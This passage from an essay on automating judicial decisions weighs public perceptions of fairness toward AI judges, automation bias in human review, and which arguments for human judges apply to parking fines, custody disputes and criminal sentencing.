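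Susskind's account is a better fit for people who go to court to have a problem solved than for people whom the state brings there, such as the burglar. If Duff is right about blame, a sentence also cannot be separated from the person who gives it in the way a refund can. Delay is a reason to add capacity of any kind. A state can shorten the wait by hiring judges, although ministries usually look at software because they cannot afford more judges.

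### What people think is fair

If people trusted only human judges, that would be a reason to keep them regardless of the philosophical arguments, since people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) ran two experiments and found that the public regards machine judges as less fair than human ones. They call this difference the human–AI fairness gap.

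The gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret. Chen and colleagues found that in some circumstances people thought a robot court no less fair than a human one. The gap also had more to do with beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than with doubts about whether the litigant could speak or the judge understood her. This suggests that much of the public's preference for human judges depends on beliefs about performance, and that many people might stop objecting to a machine if they came to believe it was accurate.

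A larger study, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, July 2026), ran two experiments in which a total of 7,651 participants rated decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Each decision came from a human, from an algorithm, or from a human who had seen an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. The last arrangement eliminated the fairness gap, even when the human hardly examined the recommendation. The effect was complete among white and conservative participants but only partial among some others.

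A ministry could take this as good news, because a brief human check seems to be enough to keep the public's trust. But automation bias tends to reduce review to this kind of minimal check, which catches few errors. If people find it as fair as a real decision, a ministry will not be able to tell from public trust when its judges have stopped reading the drafts.

The experiments are therefore good evidence of whether people will accept a procedure, but weaker evidence of whether they should. A court has authority in fact if people accept its decisions, whether or not it deserves their acceptance. France did not admit women as judges until 1946, and the all-male bench was unjust even though most people had lived with it without protest. Attitudes can also change, and The Regulatory Review suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may in time give way to demands for decisions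 by AI.

Participants in Chen and colleagues' 2026 study rated other people's cases, and the burglar might see his own sentence differently. The study also did not cover parking fines or custody.

### Which arguments apply to which case

The table shows how far each argument applies after the objections to it. The last two rows contain arguments for automation.

| Argument | Parking fine | Child custody | Prison sentence |
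|---|---|---|---|
| Real reasons | Hardly; the driver can check the facts | Yes, until a system's reasons can be tested | Yes, until a system's reasons can be tested |
| Self-government | Only if she challenges the law itself | Partly; the law leaves open a choice of values | Partly; the law leaves a wide range |
| Answerability | No; a refund and a responsible authority are enough | Yes | Yes |
| Role reversibility | Hardly | Partly | Yes, though more for jurors than for judges |
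| Mercy | Hardly | No | Yes, but only for a power to reduce the sentence |
| Being heard, and dignity | No | Partly; someone else can listen to the child | Yes, because punishment expresses blame |
| Reserve of humanity | No, if the amount is fixed | Yes | Yes, unless the law fixes the sentence |
| Quality of the result (Volokh, Huq) | Strong | Weaker, because quality is hard to test | Weaker, because quality is hard to test |
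| Delay (Susskind) | Strong | Strong | Weaker; the state brought him to court |

Nothing in the table requires a person to decide the parking fine, although the driver needs a way to reach one. The case for a human judge is strongest for the criminal sentence, mainly because of answerability and blame. Custody is the hardest of the three because it needs a judge who will answer for the decision, but the girl suffers most from waiting for one.

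Keeping people in charge of sentencing will also produce more mistakes, because a system as good as the best judge is better than most judges. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson hold that their reason applies even if machines are superior in every practical respect, but they do not say how many wrong sentences it would justify.

A court that keeps human judges could reduce the extra mistakes they make by using the arrangement Berger and colleagues recommend, in which a second judge decides when the first judge and the system disagree. Suppose judges give 1,000 sentences, and an appeal court would consider 80 of them clearly wrong, compared with 40 if the system had decided alone. If the system flags 60 of the 80 mistakes, and the second judge corrects half of those without making any correct sentence wrong, 50 mistakes remain. That is close to the system's 40, and every prisoner still has a judge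 who chose his sentence and can explain it.

The arguments also differ on whether someone may give up the human judge. The right to be heard by a person belongs to whoever is being judged, so the driver could choose an instant automated answer instead. Answerability and self-government protect everyone else too, so the burglar could not waive them because he expected the machine to be lenient. In the custody case, both parents might agree to an automated decision, but their daughter would not have agreed. Even the parents' consent would mean little if they could get the machine's decision in a day but had to wait fourteen months for a judge's.
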